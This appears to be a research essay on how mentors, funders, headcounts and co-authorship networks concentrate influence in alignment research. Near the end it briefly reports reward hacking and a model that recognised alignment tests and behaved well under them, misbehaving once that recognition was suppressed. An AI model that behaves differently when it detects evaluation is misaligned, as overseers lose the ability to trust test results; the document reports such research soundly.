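Many readers have taken the study as proof that science advances one funeral at a time. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) cites it as "empirically confirming Planck's claim". The study's title suggests this reading, and the researchers write that their results "lend credence" to the saying.

The findings support part of Planck's claim, since the death of one person does seem to change which ideas a subfield uses. But Planck was describing opponents who refuse to accept a truth and a new generation that grows up with it, and neither appears in the data. The people who came in were established scientists from other subfields, and they mostly worked on the same questions. It is unknown whether they disagreed with the star who died. "It's not a revolution," Azoulay said in the American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019). That article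 also gives the overall growth of the subfields as about 7 percent, while the published figure is 5.2 percent.

After a star died at 60 or younger, papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 11.4 percent, but the rise was only 0.9 percent when the star had been older. This pattern fits the saying even less well, because if elderly scientists were holding their fields back, the deaths of older stars should make the most difference. Older stars may already have lost some of their influence, or everyone may have expected them to leave the field soon, but the study can't establish whether either explanation is right.

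The increase was larger in subfields where the star had been working with newer ideas than other people there, so the stars were not generally behind the times. But it was also larger where activity had slowed in the years before the death, at about 14 percent compared with 7 percent in busier subfields. Presumably a subfield can slow down while its star is still the most up-to-date person in it.

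*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the deep learning revolution, concludes from research on the deaths of star scientists that resistance to new ideas stems more from established scientists' position and influence than from their age. This fits the results better than the popular version does, although the evidence on eminence is too mixed to settle the question.

The researchers did not contact the outsiders, so nobody knows what they were thinking. Undark points out that some may not have known that the star had died. Journal editors may also have accepted more papers from outsiders because they were short of papers from the star's circle. If so, the outsiders were never discouraged and had been writing the papers all along.

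### Whether the change was for the better

Azoulay and colleagues concluded in the abstract of a working paper that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". They left that judgement out of the abstract published in the *American Economic Review*, and in the article they declined to say whether the change was good or bad overall.

One reason is that the outsiders' extra papers in the star's subfields seem to have replaced papers they would have written on other subjects. The researchers infer this because they found no increase in the total output of scientists who worked on related subjects but had not collaborated with the star. If they are right, other subjects lost papers, and nobody has measured what those papers would have been worth.

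The inference is reasonable, since scientists have limited hours, but the evidence for it is indirect. This part of the analysis includes only scientists who had published in one of the star's subfields before the death. It excludes those who first entered afterwards, because their presence would itself have been a result of the death, but these newcomers account for most of the increase. The estimate for the remaining scientists is a rise of 0.3 percent, which is compatible with anything from a fall of about 11 percent to a rise of about 13 percent.

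The study also covers only the end of each star's career. A scientist whose subfield benefits from new ideas in 1995 may have created that subfield in 1970. Azoulay and colleagues think the stars' contribution over their whole careers was probably positive.

They add that gatekeeping may help a young field. Researchers who share assumptions and methods can build on each other's results without arguing about the basics. The prospect of one day controlling a field might also encourage people to take risks early on, when success is uncertain. The study does not test these suggestions, because it has no measure of how a subfield would have developed without its star in the early years.

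Zollman is more worried about the influence of superstars. He told Undark that a field needs more than one method at a time, and that superstars might "needlessly reduce the diversity of methodologies". Both views could be right at different stages of a field's development. A field with no agreed methods may need someone to supply some, while one that has used the same methods for twenty years may have more to gain from an outsider.

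### Where the findings apply

All the evidence is about academic life sciences, but Azoulay and colleagues suggest how other kinds of research might differ. In fields that need expensive, specialised equipment, such as parts of physics, whoever controls access to it will probably favour insiders as successors. Outsiders may find it easier to enter fields where people work alone or in very small groups. In industrial research, a star's reputation may count for less because employers choose problems partly by what the market will pay for.

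The researchers could test the point about equipment only roughly. About a tenth of their subfields depend on large clinical trials, which need staff, patients and infrastructure that few newcomers could assemble. The estimated increase in those subfields was 9 percent, about the same as in the others, but the sample was too small for statistical significance. A clinical trial is also a small undertaking compared with a particle accelerator or the computing clusters that some alignment researchers depend on.

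Nobody appears to have repeated the study in another science or with a different set of deaths. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) uses the same kind of subfields and adjusts for the deaths of their stars, but it studies how citations to a subfield change over time and does not retest the effect of a star's death. The evidence that outsiders enter a subfield after its star dies therefore still comes from 452 deaths in American biomedicine, the last of them in 2003.

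## How leading researchers shape who enters a field

The outsiders who move into a subfield after its star researcher dies are mostly scientists with an established reputation elsewhere. Newcomers, such as students and fellows, have no reputation yet, so they depend more on whoever will take them on. A leading researcher can attract them to a subject, train them in it, and vouch for them to employers and funders.

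Leading researchers can attract people to the field without meeting them. Yudkowsky drew people into alignment research partly with a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, according to Transformer. Training people takes closer contact. A researcher's recommendation matters most when an employer knows little else about an applicant. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that a stranger's application means "now I have to vet you", and that taking on someone he already knows is much easier.

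Leading researchers can attract newcomers to a field, train them, and recommend them for jobs, and the loss of each kind of influence should have a different effect when a researcher leaves. If the researcher mainly attracted people, fewer good newcomers will arrive. If the researcher mainly trained them, equally good newcomers will arrive but learn less. If the researcher mainly recommended them, they will learn as much as before but have more trouble finding a job. There is some evidence on attraction, but no study cleanly separates the effect of training from that of recommendations.

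### When professors leave for companies

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) examined what happened to students when AI professors left universities for industry. They used LinkedIn profiles to identify 211 professors at North American universities who joined or founded a company between 2004 and 2018. One left in 2004, compared with 40 in 2018. About a third of the 211 also kept a university post.

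The researchers then counted how many people graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found an AI start-up. They found 504 and estimated this equation:

ln(1 + F_jt) = α_t + θ_j + β·Drain_jt + φ·Rank_jt + ε_jt

F is the number of future founders who graduated from university *j* in year *t*. Drain is the average share of the university's AI professors who left each year over a period before that graduation. The α terms account for differences between graduation years, and the θ terms for lasting differences between universities, such as being close to Silicon Valley. Rank is the standing of the computer science department, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. β shows whether universities that lost more professors produced fewer founders than their own record and the general trend would suggest. This is the same logic as difference-in-differences.

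When the loss of tenured professors was one standard deviation higher, about 5 percent fewer graduates founded AI start-ups, and those who did raised about 20 percent, or $1.66 million, less in early funding. The effect on the number of founders was strongest when the departing professors worked on deep learning or came from top-ten departments. It was clear among master's and doctoral students but not among undergraduates. Departures of untenured professors had no detectable effect.

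The direction of the funding estimate is more believable than its size, which looks too large to take literally. The coefficient of −18.92 implies that if a department of ten lost one tenured professor in a three-year period (an average of 3.3 percent a year), its graduates' start-ups would raise about 46 percent less, since 1 − exp(−18.92 × 0.033) is about 0.46. One professor is unlikely to matter that much to investors several years later.

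Departures reduced the number of founders most among students who graduated four to six years later, and had no significant effect among those who graduated within three years. Gofman and Jin explain that the earlier students had already learned something from the professor, while the later ones arrived too late to do so. This explanation fits master's students best, because their courses last only a year or two. A doctoral student who takes six years may have overlapped with the professor briefly. The delay also suggests that universities did not quickly hire equally good replacements, since later students would have benefited from them.

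The departures don't seem to have deterred good students. Gofman and Jin looked at 424 AI doctoral students who had won prestigious fellowships early in their studies, and found no significant fall in the number who enrolled at universities that had recently lost professors. They conclude that the departures reduced students' knowledge of AI rather than the quality of the students who came. But a student can enrol at the same university and still choose a different subject, which a count of fellowship winners would not show.

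Unlike the scientists in the studies of sudden deaths, these professors chose to leave, so something other than their departure may explain why fewer students started companies. Companies wanted people who knew deep learning and may also have hired students from the same departments, giving them less reason to found a start-up. Gofman and Jin think this unlikely, because recruiters would not need four to six years to notice a top department. They also found no effect on graduates who founded other kinds of information technology start-up, which is evidence against a general decline of the university or its city.

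Start-ups are still an imperfect measure of research. The data don't distinguish graduates who join Google's AI laboratory or become professors from those who leave AI altogether, so research could rise even as start-ups fall. The data also don't show which research questions were taken up by graduates who didn't found start-ups.

### Doctoral students after the Nazi dismissals

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010), a study of mathematicians in Nazi Germany, comes closer to measuring research careers. Waldinger's work on professors, described earlier, found no sign that they published less after the government dismissed colleagues in their department, but this study found that doctoral students were much more vulnerable to the dismissals.

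The study covers 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. The dismissed professors made up less than a fifth of the country's mathematicians, but their papers accounted for 47 percent of the profession's citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 professors and Berlin five of its 13. Departments could not easily replace them, partly because the German states did not want to pay a successor's salary on top of the dismissed professor's pension.

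In Waldinger's sample, 25 percent of those with a doctorate from a top-ten department eventually became full professors, compared with 12 percent of the rest. Some of that gap must exist because good students seek out good departments, so Waldinger used only the changes in quality that the dismissals caused. He measured a department's quality by how often, on average, other researchers had cited its professors' work from before the dismissals. He then estimated how much the dismissals had changed that average and checked whether students' careers had changed with it.

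Aachen's technical university lost three of its seven professors, but the average quality of its faculty rose because those three had been cited less than the four who stayed. Cases like this helped Waldinger separate the effect of having worse professors from the effect of having fewer.

| Outcome | All students | Effect of one standard deviation higher faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
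| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received at least one citation | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and some lasted for decades. The students who suffered most had highly cited supervisors, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010). Waldinger attributes the difference between students and professors to their networks. Professors have co-authors elsewhere, while young researchers do not yet know many people outside their own university.

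That explanation fits both training and vouching. A student who lost an eminent supervisor lost the person who would have corrected the dissertation and recommended the student for a chair. Most of the dismissed professors soon emigrated, so they could do little of either. The data include only people who finished their doctorates. If some students gave up after losing a supervisor, the damage to entry into the field was larger than the table shows.

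### Staying close to a mentor's topics

Neither study measured whether students copied their professors' interests. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared what mentors and their former students worked on in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, using about 500,000 mentoring relationships and nearly ten million papers published between 1960 and 2021.

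For each mentor and student, the researchers built a network of both people's papers, linking two papers whenever a later one cited them together. They treated each cluster in the network as a topic. If a student published on two of the mentor's topics and two others, half of the student's topics were new. The researchers also measured distance by counting the links between the student's papers and the mentor's.

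Students who moved a moderate distance from their mentor's topics were cited more than those who stayed very close or moved very far. Highly cited scientists had often started in one of the mentor's secondary topics, where the mentor had published relatively little, and developed their own questions from there. The pattern was clearest among students who eventually surpassed their mentors.

Students who kept writing often with their mentor also tended to have less impact, while those who worked with the mentor's other collaborators tended to have more. Xing and colleagues give the anatomist Giuseppe Levi as their example of a mentor whose students moved on. He trained Salvador Luria, Renato Dulbecco and Rita Levi-Montalcini, who all went into different fields and later won Nobel Prizes.

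The earlier studies of mentors and protégés that Xing's team reviewed mostly agree. One line of work found that science and engineering students were more likely to succeed in academia if their topics diverged from their mentor's. Another found that people from large research groups were less likely to stay in research, but those who stayed did better. A popular mentor may therefore bring many people into a field, but a smaller share of them may stay.

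These findings are only correlations. More able or confident students may both leave their mentors' topics and write better papers, in which case telling other students to leave would not help. Xing and colleagues also included only scientists with at least 20 publications, so their data leave out anyone who chose an unusual topic, failed and left research early. This omission probably makes independence look safer than it is.

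### How alignment programmes match people with mentors

In alignment research, many newcomers learn from a mentor for a few months instead of several years. The first full-scale MATS programme, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and seven mentors. The summer 2026 programme, the largest so far, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, and some then get funding to continue for another 6 to 12 months.

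Applicants to MATS first choose a broad track, such as empirical research, theory or policy. Those who get through apply to streams, each of which has a research agenda and one or more mentors. In an analysis of its selection process, MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants for the summer programme. About 600 reached the final stage, where each stream ranked its candidates, and about 120 received offers. People already working on an agenda therefore choose which applicants join them.

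Fellows then have varying degrees of say over their project. In a cybersecurity stream, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. In a stream on AI control, which develops ways to prevent harm from AI systems that may not be trustworthy, fellows are offered several projects but can also propose their own. In the "megastream", dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects at the start. Fellows spend about a week trying some out, then state their preferences. Whoever pitched the project usually becomes the main mentor and has the final say on its milestones.

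Some mentors reach far more people than others. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, which may be roughly a tenth of the more than 500 researchers the programme had supported by early 2026. But the number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows since 2022, raising the ratio from about one mentor for every four fellows to almost one per fellow. This reduces a typical mentor's influence on the programme and may increase the influence of whoever selects the mentors.

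For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 would-be mentors asked MATS for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80 fellows. It chose mentors based on what experts from several parts of the field thought of their research directions, so these experts influence newcomers without ever meeting them.

MATS fellows seem to value both the training and the endorsement. In a 2025 survey of alumni, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The survey covers only alumni who chose to answer, and those with successful careers were probably more willing to respond.

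Applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation also had a clear advantage in selection for the programme, according to MATS's analysis. These references predicted mentors' later ratings only modestly, and mostly because applicants who had them also had other strengths that reviewers could already see. Relying on references may therefore favour people already in the community somewhat more than their ability justifies.

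### The shortage of supervisors

MATS had too many mentors, which is odd because others in the field complain of having too few. An Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, summarises 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. It reports that organisations reject many promising candidates because they have too few senior people to supervise juniors. AI automation is making the problem worse by raising the standard that new researchers have to meet.

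Mentoring a MATS fellow for an hour a week over one summer is a small commitment, and MATS employs research managers who share the work. An organisation that hires the same person has to supervise them for years. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) reported from interviews that organisations with 10 to 30 staff particularly wanted people who could communicate and manage well. Training programmes can therefore expand for some time without easing the shortage of supervisors, and may make competition for jobs harsher.

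The shortage of supervisors gives those who can supervise more influence over the field's direction. If only a few teams can take on juniors, a newcomer with an unusual idea has to work on one of those teams' agendas or work alone. A team that loses its main supervisor may also have to stop hiring, even if its funding is secure. Still, most of the people reporting the shortage run or fund organisations that want to hire, and nobody seems to have counted how many juniors the field's senior researchers could supervise.

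### Whether training copies existing agendas

The case against mentor-led training is that it reproduces what the current mentors believe. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 52 percent of fellows' presentations were about interpretability. A reader argued in the comments that fellows' interests were a result of the mentors and selection process, "not an immutable characteristic of the world", and wanted many more mentors in governance.

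The incentives can sustain themselves. According to Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, academics who study language models, wrote in 2024 that student interest had drawn their own colleagues towards mechanistic interpretability. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients," they explained. Other language researchers complained that the new trainees paid little attention to earlier academic work and reinvented existing methods. A beginner who learns the field from one mentor may not know that an older literature exists.

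The usual reply is that beginners need to be given an agenda. Someone with three months and little experience is unlikely to find a good new question, but can learn how to do research by working on somebody else's. Waldinger's results support this, since students did much worse without good professors. Xing and colleagues' results also support it, because the most successful students in their data kept some connection with their mentors' work.

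A student can start on a mentor's question without reducing the field's variety if they move on later. MATS says that fellows become more independent during the programme, and about 10 percent of alumni have co-founded organisations or research teams, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. But people from the megastream often go on to work at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI, which also supply many of its mentors. They may then spend years working with the people who trained them on closely related projects.

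Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of mentors' topics with their fellows' later work. MATS reports that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but that figure does not show how many changed agendas. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* quotes one former fellow who was turning an idea from the programme into a PhD project and another whose postdoctoral job had nothing to do with alignment. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) classifies the projects offered by MATS and three similar programmes, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. A comparison could start from these project lists, since they record what mentors want done, but it would also need data on what the fellows went on to study.

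Even if former fellows work on much the same questions as their mentors, that would not prove that the mentors influenced them, since people apply to streams that already interest them. A better test would take applicants whom two streams had ranked about equally and compare what they were working on five years after joining one or the other. Another would compare the summer 2026 fellows with the roughly 63 applicants on the waiting list who narrowly missed a place. If both groups end up working on much the same questions, the mentors had less influence than their critics suppose.

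## How concentrated alignment research is

A few people can influence most of a field more easily if the field is small. Alignment research is small by any count, but how concentrated it is depends on whether one looks at people, teams, funders or places.

### Counting the people

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the most detailed recent headcount, lists 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety work, with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff. Another 49 organisations do policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, with 500 staff.

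*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (leopold, March 2023) estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world. McAleese's 2022 estimate for technical AI safety was also about 300. Taken at face value, the 2022 and 2025 figures show that the technical field doubled in three years, growing about 26 percent a year. Some of that increase is not real, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed.

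To estimate each organisation's staff, McAleese looked at its website, LinkedIn and its publications, and then made "an intuitive guess". Several readers thought the total was too low. McAleese agreed with one of them, an academic, that it covers only people at organisations known for AI safety. It leaves out university researchers who do the same work without calling it AI safety.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's updates had raised the estimates for past years, and inferred that the true number today might be 50 to 100 percent higher than his estimate. The past estimates rose partly because the new model assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded, which inflates the early years. It gives about 50 researchers for 2015, but a reader who was around at the time remembers at most 30. So the field has probably grown faster than the 21 percent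 a year that the model implies.

### Who counts as working on alignment

All these numbers are for AI safety, which is broader than alignment. Nguyen and peterbarnett argued in *PSA* (June 2026) that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. They had been talking to someone who assumed that much of the AI safety community was doing this work.

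Their list was short: the Alignment Research Center, which is pursuing an idea of Paul Christiano's; "probably" Sequent, a group that had announced itself the day before; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered university and independent researchers. At DeepMind they counted work on agent foundations (the mathematical study of goals and decision-making) and some work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge them.

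One reply put the number doing "direct alignment work" at probably a few hundred. The two estimates differ mainly because they use different definitions.

| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Work that directly tries to find out how to align superintelligent AI | Also work on aligning existing AI systems, or on understanding how well aligned they are |
| Examples | The Alignment Research Center's theory, agent foundations | Also interpretability, supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check, and studies of how training generalises |
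| Size | A handful of groups | A few hundred people |

The case for the narrow definition is that methods that work on today's models may fail on much more capable ones. Commenters who leaned toward this definition added that someone trying to improve current models will tend to choose methods that depend on the model being weak. The commenter who counted a few hundred people disagreed, arguing that many of the techniques will probably stay useful as AI improves, and that researchers increasingly hope to align slightly superhuman systems first and then use them to help align the next ones.

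Others who replied to *PSA* questioned whether the narrow definition was consistent. One asked why the Alignment Research Center's speculative form of interpretability counted when work building on current interpretability did not. Another pointed out that debate will not work at every level of capability either. Nguyen and peterbarnett later called their original title "unnecessarily provocative" and said they weren't confident about where to draw the line.

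The broad definition fits ordinary usage better, since people also use "alignment research" for work on existing AI systems. McAleese's list gives a similar figure of roughly 450 to 490 people, without the organisations it classes under evaluations, security, forecasting and "lock-in risk". Some of those counted run training programmes or offices for other researchers.

The narrow definition is still useful for studying dependence, because a field of several hundred people can contain research agendas that very few of them work on. McAleese estimates that the Alignment Research Center has four staff. If Christiano's idea turned out to be wrong, or those four people left, most alignment researchers would carry on as before, but that approach might have no one working on it.

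### Teams

By McAleese's estimates, no team dominates. The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest with 50 technical staff, followed by Anthropic with 40, METR with 31, Google DeepMind with 30 and Goodfire, an interpretability company, with 29. Apart Research, which runs short research events, may also be among the five largest, but the forum version of the list included it twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. With either figure, the five largest teams have about 30 percent of the total staff. More than half of the organisations have five people or fewer.

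One way to summarise such a list is the effective number of teams. If s₁, s₂ and so on are each team's share of the people, it is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

If four teams each have a quarter of the people, N is 4. If one of the four has 97 percent and the others have 1 percent each, N is about 1.06, close to the value for a single team. For McAleese's list, N is about 30, so the field is about as spread out as one with 30 teams of equal size.

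That result depends heavily on the figures for AI companies, which are the hardest to estimate from outside. McAleese counts 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together, only 15 of them at OpenAI. One reader found these figures surprisingly low, and another thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and accepted that the numbers might be too low.

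Olson (2026) gave a much higher count in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, but wrote that the people working on making AI safe might still fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the count at roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their combined workforce. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

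Using these figures instead of McAleese's raises the companies' share of technical staff from 14 percent to about 40 percent. If Anthropic and DeepMind split the remaining 170 people equally, the effective number of teams falls from 30 to about 13. Mentat complains that the column leaves "safety" undefined, and some of the 373 probably run safeguards for products instead of doing research. The true figure for alignment research is probably between the two estimates, but nobody outside the companies can say where.

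Headcounts also can't show how many people work on each agenda. McAleese gives every organisation one category, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. He lists only 11 people at organisations he classes under AI control, although researchers at other organisations work on control too.

### The usual skew of scientific output

In most sciences a few people write a large share of the papers, so it would not be surprising to find the same in alignment research. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. If this pattern held exactly, 61 percent of authors would have written only one paper.

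The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that half of a field's papers come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total number of authors. Price's rule implies even more inequality than Lotka's law and usually exaggerates it, but the two together give a useful range. In a field of 600 authors, about 25 would write half the papers under Price's rule, compared with about 90 under Lotka's law if the most prolific author has about 20 papers.

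If a few dozen people were on half of all alignment papers, that concentration would therefore be normal, but the number of people would be unusually small. Under Price's rule, about 245 people would write half the papers in a field of 60,000. Each of them would matter less than each of the few dozen in alignment, and someone else would be more likely to have the same expertise.

There seems to be no published count of papers per author for alignment research alone. The nearest is in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which covers AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned with present harms such as bias. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used a keyword search followed by a language model to select those on either field. This left 6,442 papers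 by 20,690 authors, 78 percent of whom had written only one of them.

That is more than the 61 percent Lotka's law predicts, but it doesn't mean that a small elite writes an unusually large share of the papers. Both fields grew quickly over a short period, so many authors were new, and others will have come only briefly from elsewhere in machine learning.

### Links between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller mainly studied how well the two fields are connected. They conclude that the connection is extremely fragile because it relies on a handful of people. That conclusion is about the link between the fields, so it isn't evidence that alignment research itself depends on a few researchers. The paper's own results also don't support the claim of fragility.

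Roytburg and Miller built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written together. A path is a chain of these links. If Dina, who works on safety, has written with Emil, and Emil has written with Farah, who works on ethics, a path of two links joins Dina to Farah. If no shorter chain joins them, this is their shortest path, and Emil is a bridge author. Roytburg and Miller also treated two people as closer if they had written more papers together.

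They also found that 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers pass through the best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, and 88.1 percent pass through the top 5 percent.

A few people will be on many of the shortest paths in almost any network where some members have far more links than others. To see how much of the result was due to this, Roytburg and Miller made two kinds of randomised network. In the first, they kept every link but shuffled the labels for who worked on safety and who on ethics. In the second, they gave each author the same number of co-authors as before, but chosen at random. They also removed the best-connected authors from the original network and both randomised ones, 50 at a time, and recalculated the shares.

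| Authors removed | Real network: top 1% / top 5% | Shuffled labels: top 1% / top 5% | Random co-authors: top 1% / top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% / 88.1% | 52.9% / 86.4% | 38.3% / 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% / 84.9% | 14.1% / 82.5% | 3.6% / 63.4% |
| 100 | 0% / 81.8% | 0% / 77.5% | 0% / 44.2% |
| 150 | 0% / 64.3% | 0% / 59.8% | 0% / 28.9% |
| 200 | 0% / 50.8% | 0% / 47.5% | 0% / 18.3% |

The first row shows that the top authors are on more paths than chance would predict. But the share is still 52.9 percent when the labels are random, so most of the 58.0 percent reflects how AI researchers in general write papers together, rather than anything specific to safety and ethics.

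Roytburg and Miller base the claim of fragility on the later rows. They write that connectivity falls much faster in the real network than in the randomised ones, and they stress that the paths through the top 1 percent "vanish entirely" after 100 authors are removed. But removing the top authors necessarily removes the paths through them, and the share of such paths reaches zero at the same point in both randomised networks.

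The figures for the top 5 percent also contradict the claim. After 200 removals, the top 5 percent's share in the real network is still 58 percent of its starting value, slightly more than the 55 percent with shuffled labels and much more than the 24 percent with random co-authors.

There is better evidence that the two fields are somewhat separate. Five or fewer links connect the safety researcher to the ethics researcher in 16.9 percent of pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are random. Roytburg and Miller also report that 83.1 percent of collaborations are between people in the same field, or 90.7 percent without the 400 best-connected authors. However, 51 percent of the authors in the network had a record that mixed the two fields. The reported percentages add up only if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics or between the two, so the calculation must have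 left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field. Either choice could make the fields look further apart than they are.

Even if the finding of fragility had been correct, it would not have shown how much alignment research depends on a few researchers. If every bridge author retired, safety researchers might hear less about ethics but still work on the same problems. The study also leaves out preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much alignment research appears. Its network would not include someone like Ben, who writes influential forum posts in the invented example.

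### Funders

Funding is much more concentrated than the research workforce. According to Longterm Wiki, Coefficient Giving spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023 and was probably the largest funder in the world. In late 2025, Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI".

Newer figures are much higher. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, which lists the field's donors, puts Coefficient's AI safety giving at $400 million across 226 grants in 2025, with a forecast of $1 billion for 2026. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with Transformer's lower one, which covers nearly two years. The two probably count different grants, and some grants may have become public only later.

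| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | not compared |

Coefficient gave 82 percent of these four funders' total in 2025 and was due to give 59 percent in 2026. The effective number of funders, calculated in the same way as for teams, rises from 1.5 to 2.4. Including smaller donors would lower both shares, and some money may appear twice because funders give to each other's programmes. The bulletin covers all of AI safety and leaves out what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams. Still, a non-profit that Coefficient turns down has had few other funders to ask for a grant of similar size.

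American biomedicine also has a dominant funder, the NIH, but the NIH relies on panels of outside scientists, while at Coefficient a staff of about 70 covers all of AI safety. Coefficient may also influence how other donors spend their money. Manifund, which keeps an updated version of the bulletin, notes that in October 2026 Coefficient appointed a managing director to expand its work advising other major philanthropists.

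New donors make the field less dependent on Coefficient's judgement, but they may not make its funding much more secure. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that the established donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient, also have much of their wealth tied to AI.

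If Chen is right, a fall in the value of AI companies would hit most of the field's donors at once. Chen asked people who know the field how likely an 80 percent fall was within two years, and one guessed somewhat more than 10 percent. Another suggested that such a fall might not matter much, since extra safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

### Places

Transformer describes alignment researchers and their funders as living and working in "the same handful of buildings" in a few cities, mainly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. McAleese's list fits that description, since the nine largest organisations on it, excluding Apart Research, are all headquartered in one of those two places and account for around 40 percent of the technical staff.

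Alignment research is concentrated in English-speaking countries partly because the AI industry is there. Anthropic and OpenAI are in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is in London. AI talent in general is less concentrated there. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* finds that the United States and China are both extending their lead in producing and attracting top researchers. But McAleese's technical list has one group in China, a team of about ten at Peking University.

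China almost certainly has more alignment researchers than that. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the Beijing organisation Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Much of that work comes from university groups, which lists of organisations known for AI safety tend to miss. A reader of McAleese's analysis had recommended looking for uncounted researchers at Chinese research institutes. The community around London and the Bay Area is clearly concentrated, but its own headcounts may overstate its share of the world's alignment research.

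## How individuals have set the direction of alignment research

In a field of a few hundred people, one researcher can influence which questions many others work on by mentoring, naming a problem, leading a team with access to the newest models, advising a funder or deciding what colleagues may publish. Headcounts and grant totals do not measure this influence.

### How one person's judgement spreads

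Yudkowsky's early writing gave alignment research its subject. In the early 2000s he argued that an AI able to improve itself could become far more capable than people, and that it would not share their goals unless someone worked out how to make it share them. His arguments gave machine learning researchers little to test.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google, and four co-authors described five problems that people could study in ordinary machine learning systems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover the mess up. Another was scalable oversight, or supervising a system when checking its work often is impractical. Ten years later, researchers replying to *PSA* still used both terms to describe current work, though the problems might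 have attracted as much work under other names.

The term for a problem can also imply a view of which research matters. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the field's research agendas and listed most of them under a person's name, as in "John Wentworth & Natural Abstractions". He judged them by whether they dealt with what he called the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. He concluded that, by this standard, hardly anyone was working on the central problem. Researchers who doubted that such a turn would happen had no reason to accept this conclusion.

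Leaders of teams inside AI companies can study unreleased models, which outsiders cannot. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its existing alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that was associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Google DeepMind's interpretability team soon opened *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) with this result and urged other researchers to do more work of this kind.

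Funders often ask researchers for technical advice. When Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors. Both had co-written *Concrete Problems*. The disclosure shows that researchers could influence funding in this way, but not how much difference their advice made.

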